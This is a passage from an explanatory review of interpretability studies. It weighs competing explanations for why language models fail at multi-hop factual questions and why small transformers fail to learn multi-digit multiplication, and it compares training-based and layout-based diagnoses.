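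The evidence that the bridge appears later in failures is also mixed. In Llama 3 8B, it first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. But the difference was much smaller in Llama 2 7B, and in two of the six models the bridge appeared slightly earlier in failures.

### Weak recall in the early layers

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain the same rescues differently. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, with different strengths, and that attention in later layers selects the answer. For example, "spouse", "performer" and "Imagine" together might bring up Yoko Ono before the model has identified Lennon. In their account, the model fails if this early recall is too weak or if the later layers don't select the right answer.

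On this account, back-patching works because a state from a later layer contains more information about the answer, and inserting it earlier strengthens the weak recall, even if the model didn't identify the bridge entity late. Both accounts predict that back-patching will help, so its success doesn't distinguish between them.

If the model works through the hops in sequence, the bridge entity should appear before the answer, but if it recalls several facts at once, the answer can appear first. Liu and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 8B. Among questions where Patchscopes found both entities, the answer appeared before the first bridge in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions.

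These results are evidence against a strict sequence, at least for longer questions. But Patchscopes can produce random text when applied to early layers, and Liu and colleagues warn that this text may include a common country or city that happens to be correct. They filtered the output to reduce this problem. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the answer still came first on average, though only narrowly under one filter (layer 5.8 versus 5.9). In GPT-J, the other model they studied, the first bridge appeared before the answer on average for questions of every length.

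The order test also used only questions that the models had answered correctly, so it shows that a model can sometimes succeed without following the sequence, but not why it fails on other questions. Liu and colleagues do report that later entities are harder to find in the early layers when a model fails, as they would expect. That could be a cause of the failure or another effect of whatever went wrong. They describe part of their interpretation as hypothesis-driven.

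Another experiment could test the accounts more directly by taking a question that the model answers correctly only with back-patching and replacing Lennon in the patched state with another married musician. If the model looks up the bridge's spouse, its answer should change to that musician's spouse. If the patch mainly strengthens a direct association between the question and Yoko Ono, the model should often still answer Yoko Ono.

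### Different questions may fail for different reasons

Both accounts may be partly right. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for bridge entities in Llama 3 3B by applying the model's output layer to its hidden states. The English antonym usually appeared in these states when the model had to give the Spanish translation of a word's antonym, but a film's director usually didn't appear when it had to give the director's birth year, even when the answer was right. Across tasks, whether the bridge appeared was only weakly related to accuracy ($r^2 = 0.22$). A late bridge can't easily explain a failure on a task that the model normally does without a detectable bridge.

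Other experiments show that the form of the bridge matters. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned models on new facts, such as that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The models could state the new facts, but they correctly answered only about 30% of questions that used one as a first step, such as "Who is the head of state of this person's country?" They correctly answered just over half of comparable questions based on facts they already knew.

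Shi replaced the hidden state at the bridge phrase ("the country she is a citizen of") with the state the same model produces when it reads the country's name in a neutral sentence. On questions written as sentences to complete, this raised the accuracy of fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models from 21–28% to about 55%. Inserting the state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The second step was therefore largely intact, but fine-tuning had trained the model to output "Japan" without making the bridge phrase represent Japan in the layers that the second step reads.

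The same replacement also helped the model before fine-tuning, raising its accuracy from 51% to 68%. Some ordinary two-hop failures therefore seem to come from a poorly represented bridge. Since the replacement supplies the correct bridge, the 32% of questions the model still got wrong must fail for some other reason. In a related test, inserting the bridge helped in early and middle layers but not in late ones. This supports Biran and colleagues' view that a bridge can appear too late to be used, though it doesn't show how often that happens in practice.

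Training can also determine whether the later layers can use the bridge. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts and on questions that combined some of them. It learned to answer new combinations if the second fact had appeared as the second step of a training question, but stayed near chance if that fact had appeared only on its own.

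Zhang and colleagues found that the lower layers identified the bridge in both cases. When the model learned a fact in isolation, its lower layers retrieved the answer and its upper layers only had to output it, so the upper layers never learned to look up that fact from the bridge. This explanation resembles Biran and colleagues', but the number of layers alone can't explain the failure, because the same network succeeded with other facts.

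Two repairs worked. One trained the upper layers to look up the neglected facts from hidden states. The other made the upper and lower halves share weights and ran the input through them twice, so the second pass could use whatever the first had learned. In the original design, this raised accuracy to 97% when only the second fact had been absent from the training combinations, and to 84% when both had been. A researcher who tried only the first repair might blame the upper layers' training, while one who tried only the second might blame the architecture.

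*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) also attributes the failure to training. Its models could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but for a held-out group of people they rarely answered correctly when asked for "the birthday of X's friend".

### Which digits a product depends on

The dispute about multiplication concerns small models trained only to multiply. It has little bearing on current AI systems that reason in text or use tools, since they can write out the steps or call a calculator.

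In long multiplication, each digit of the product depends on several pairs of input digits and on a carry. Let $a_0$ be the last digit of the first number, $a_1$ the one before it, and so on, with $b_0, b_1, \ldots$ for the second number. For place $k$, counted from the right and starting at zero, the running sum is

$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1},$$

where $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the previous place. The digit to write is the last digit of $\hat c_k$, and the rest is the next carry. For 47 × 86:

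| Place | Products of digits | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 8 = 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Thousands | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The product is 4,042. Its units digit depends only on 7 and 6, but every other digit depends on all four input digits, partly through carries. With two four-digit numbers, the thousands digit depends on ten digit products, four directly and six through carries. A model that writes the product digit by digit has to combine all this information from different places in the text.

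### The case against the training procedure

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two transformers of the same design, each with two layers of four attention heads, to multiply four-digit numbers. One learned from questions and answers alone, which the researchers call standard fine-tuning. It got about 81% of digits right but less than 1% of whole products. Training it longer didn't help, and a model with 12 layers did no better.

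The other model was trained with implicit chain of thought. At first, its training examples included the intermediate calculations between the question and the answer. After each pass through the data, the researchers removed eight more tokens from the start of these calculations, until only the question and answer remained. This model got 100% of test products right without writing any steps.

To compare the two models, Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on the score of each output digit. In the successful model, the middle digits of the product responded to the input digits they should depend on, but some of these effects were missing in the failed model. Linear probes also recovered the running sum much more accurately from the successful model. A poor probe result alone wouldn't prove that the failed model lacked this information, but it is consistent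 with the missing effects.

The successful model's attention patterns show that each first-layer head attends to a pair of digits and stores information about their product at an intermediate position. The second layer then collects the relevant products from these positions. For the hundreds digit, for example, one first-layer head attends to $a_1$ and $b_1$, while another attends to $a_0$ and $b_2$.

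The failed model first learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits in between. To test whether it had lacked guidance towards the intermediate results, Bai and colleagues trained the same design on questions and answers with an extra loss:

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda L_{\text{aux}}, \qquad L_{\text{aux}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2} \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k^h - \hat c_k\right)^2.$$

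Here $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss, $\lambda$ is the weight of the extra loss, and $z_k^h$ is a linear prediction of the running sum from the output of head $h$ in the second layer. With this addition, the model reached 99% accuracy. It learned an attention pattern similar to that of the first successful model, but one of its heads attended to all the required digits at once, so the two repairs produced slightly different mechanisms.

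Both repairs show that two layers are enough for this task, so a lack of capacity can't explain the small model's failure. Bai and colleagues blame the training procedure, which left the model in a local optimum where it had learned the easy digits but not the long-range connections needed for the rest. Size may still affect how easily a model escapes such an optimum. Bai and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a model with 2 billion parameters reached 95% accuracy after standard fine-tuning, though under different conditions.

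### The case against the layout

Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that the long-range connections come from writing the numbers as a line of digits and giving them to a model that processes the whole line in a fixed number of layers, rather than from multiplication itself.

Wei instead uses binary numbers and puts the product $a_i b_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$ of a grid. The products then move diagonally, one cell at a time, into the first column, where the model adds them and passes carries to the next row. Each step uses only neighbouring cells. For example, 3 × 3 is 11 × 11 in binary, so the grid contains four ones. They add up to 1, 2 and 1 in the first three places, and after carrying, the result is 1001, or nine.

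A neural cellular automaton, a small network that repeatedly applies the same local rule to every cell, learned these steps with 321 parameters. Wei trained it on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, and it made no mistakes when tested on numbers of up to 4,096 bits. Transformers and a Mamba model with the same grid and training learned to predict single steps perfectly but failed when they had to repeat the steps on larger grids. The grid alone was therefore not enough, and Wei blames the combination of layout and architecture.

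The new layout also supplies every digit product in advance, whereas the failed transformer in the 2025 study had to find the right pairs and multiply them. Wei's network learns from intermediate results too, since its training targets include the correct next state of the grid and not just the final product. Because the experiment changed the number base, architecture, training targets and number of steps along with the layout, it is hard to tell how much the layout contributed.

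### Do the explanations conflict?

The two studies mostly answer different questions. Bai and colleagues ask why one transformer failed when another of the same design succeeded. Training can explain the difference, but the layout of the numbers can't, because both transformers received them as a line of digits. Wei compares different architectures and asks why models that can learn multiplication at one length fail on much longer numbers. Wei accepts that transformers have enough capacity to multiply numbers of a fixed length.

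They do disagree about what to conclude from a partial success. Wei argues that repairs such as implicit chain of thought have strengthened a wrong diagnosis, because they help enough that researchers keep treating long-range connections as the real difficulty. But Wei acknowledges that the connections are real in the layout Bai and colleagues used. A model given numbers in that layout has to learn them. Wei's criticism is stronger for longer numbers. Testing the successful four-digit model on five-digit numbers would show whether it had learned a general method.

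A fairer comparison of the two explanations would use one transformer and numbers of a fixed length, and vary only the layout and the training targets. Bai and colleagues have already shown that a transformer reading digits in a line fails when trained on final answers alone and succeeds with guidance on intermediate results. The most informative missing case is a transformer reading digits in a grid and trained on final answers alone. If it succeeded, either change would be enough to fix the model, so neither the layout nor the training would be the only cause. If it failed, changing the layout would not be enough for this transformer.

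### Why a cure need not reveal the cause

A repair shows that a model would have succeeded under the changed conditions. It may have removed the original fault or let the model skip the step that went wrong. Giving the failed transformer a calculator, for example, would correct its answers without teaching it to combine the digits.

Several repairs together can provide more evidence about the cause than one alone. Implicit chain of thought, the extra loss and Wei's grid all help the model with intermediate results, which suggests that learning these results was the hard part. But an earlier study that Wei cites raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% without this help, by combining other changes, including greater depth, reversed digits and training that progressed from short numbers to long ones.

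Researchers can test a proposed cause more directly by introducing the fault into a working model. Shi did this with models trained to represent new facts in a usable form. Putting the old entity back into the bridge phrase reduced their accuracy from just over 50% to between 12% and 31%. This result and the repair are good evidence that the wrong bridge causes failures in fine-tuned models.

A similar experiment could test the claim that the second step comes too late. In questions that Llama 3 8B answers correctly, a researcher could delay the bridge from reaching the last word. The delay would have to match the average in this model's real failures, about three layers, because a long enough delay would make any model fail.
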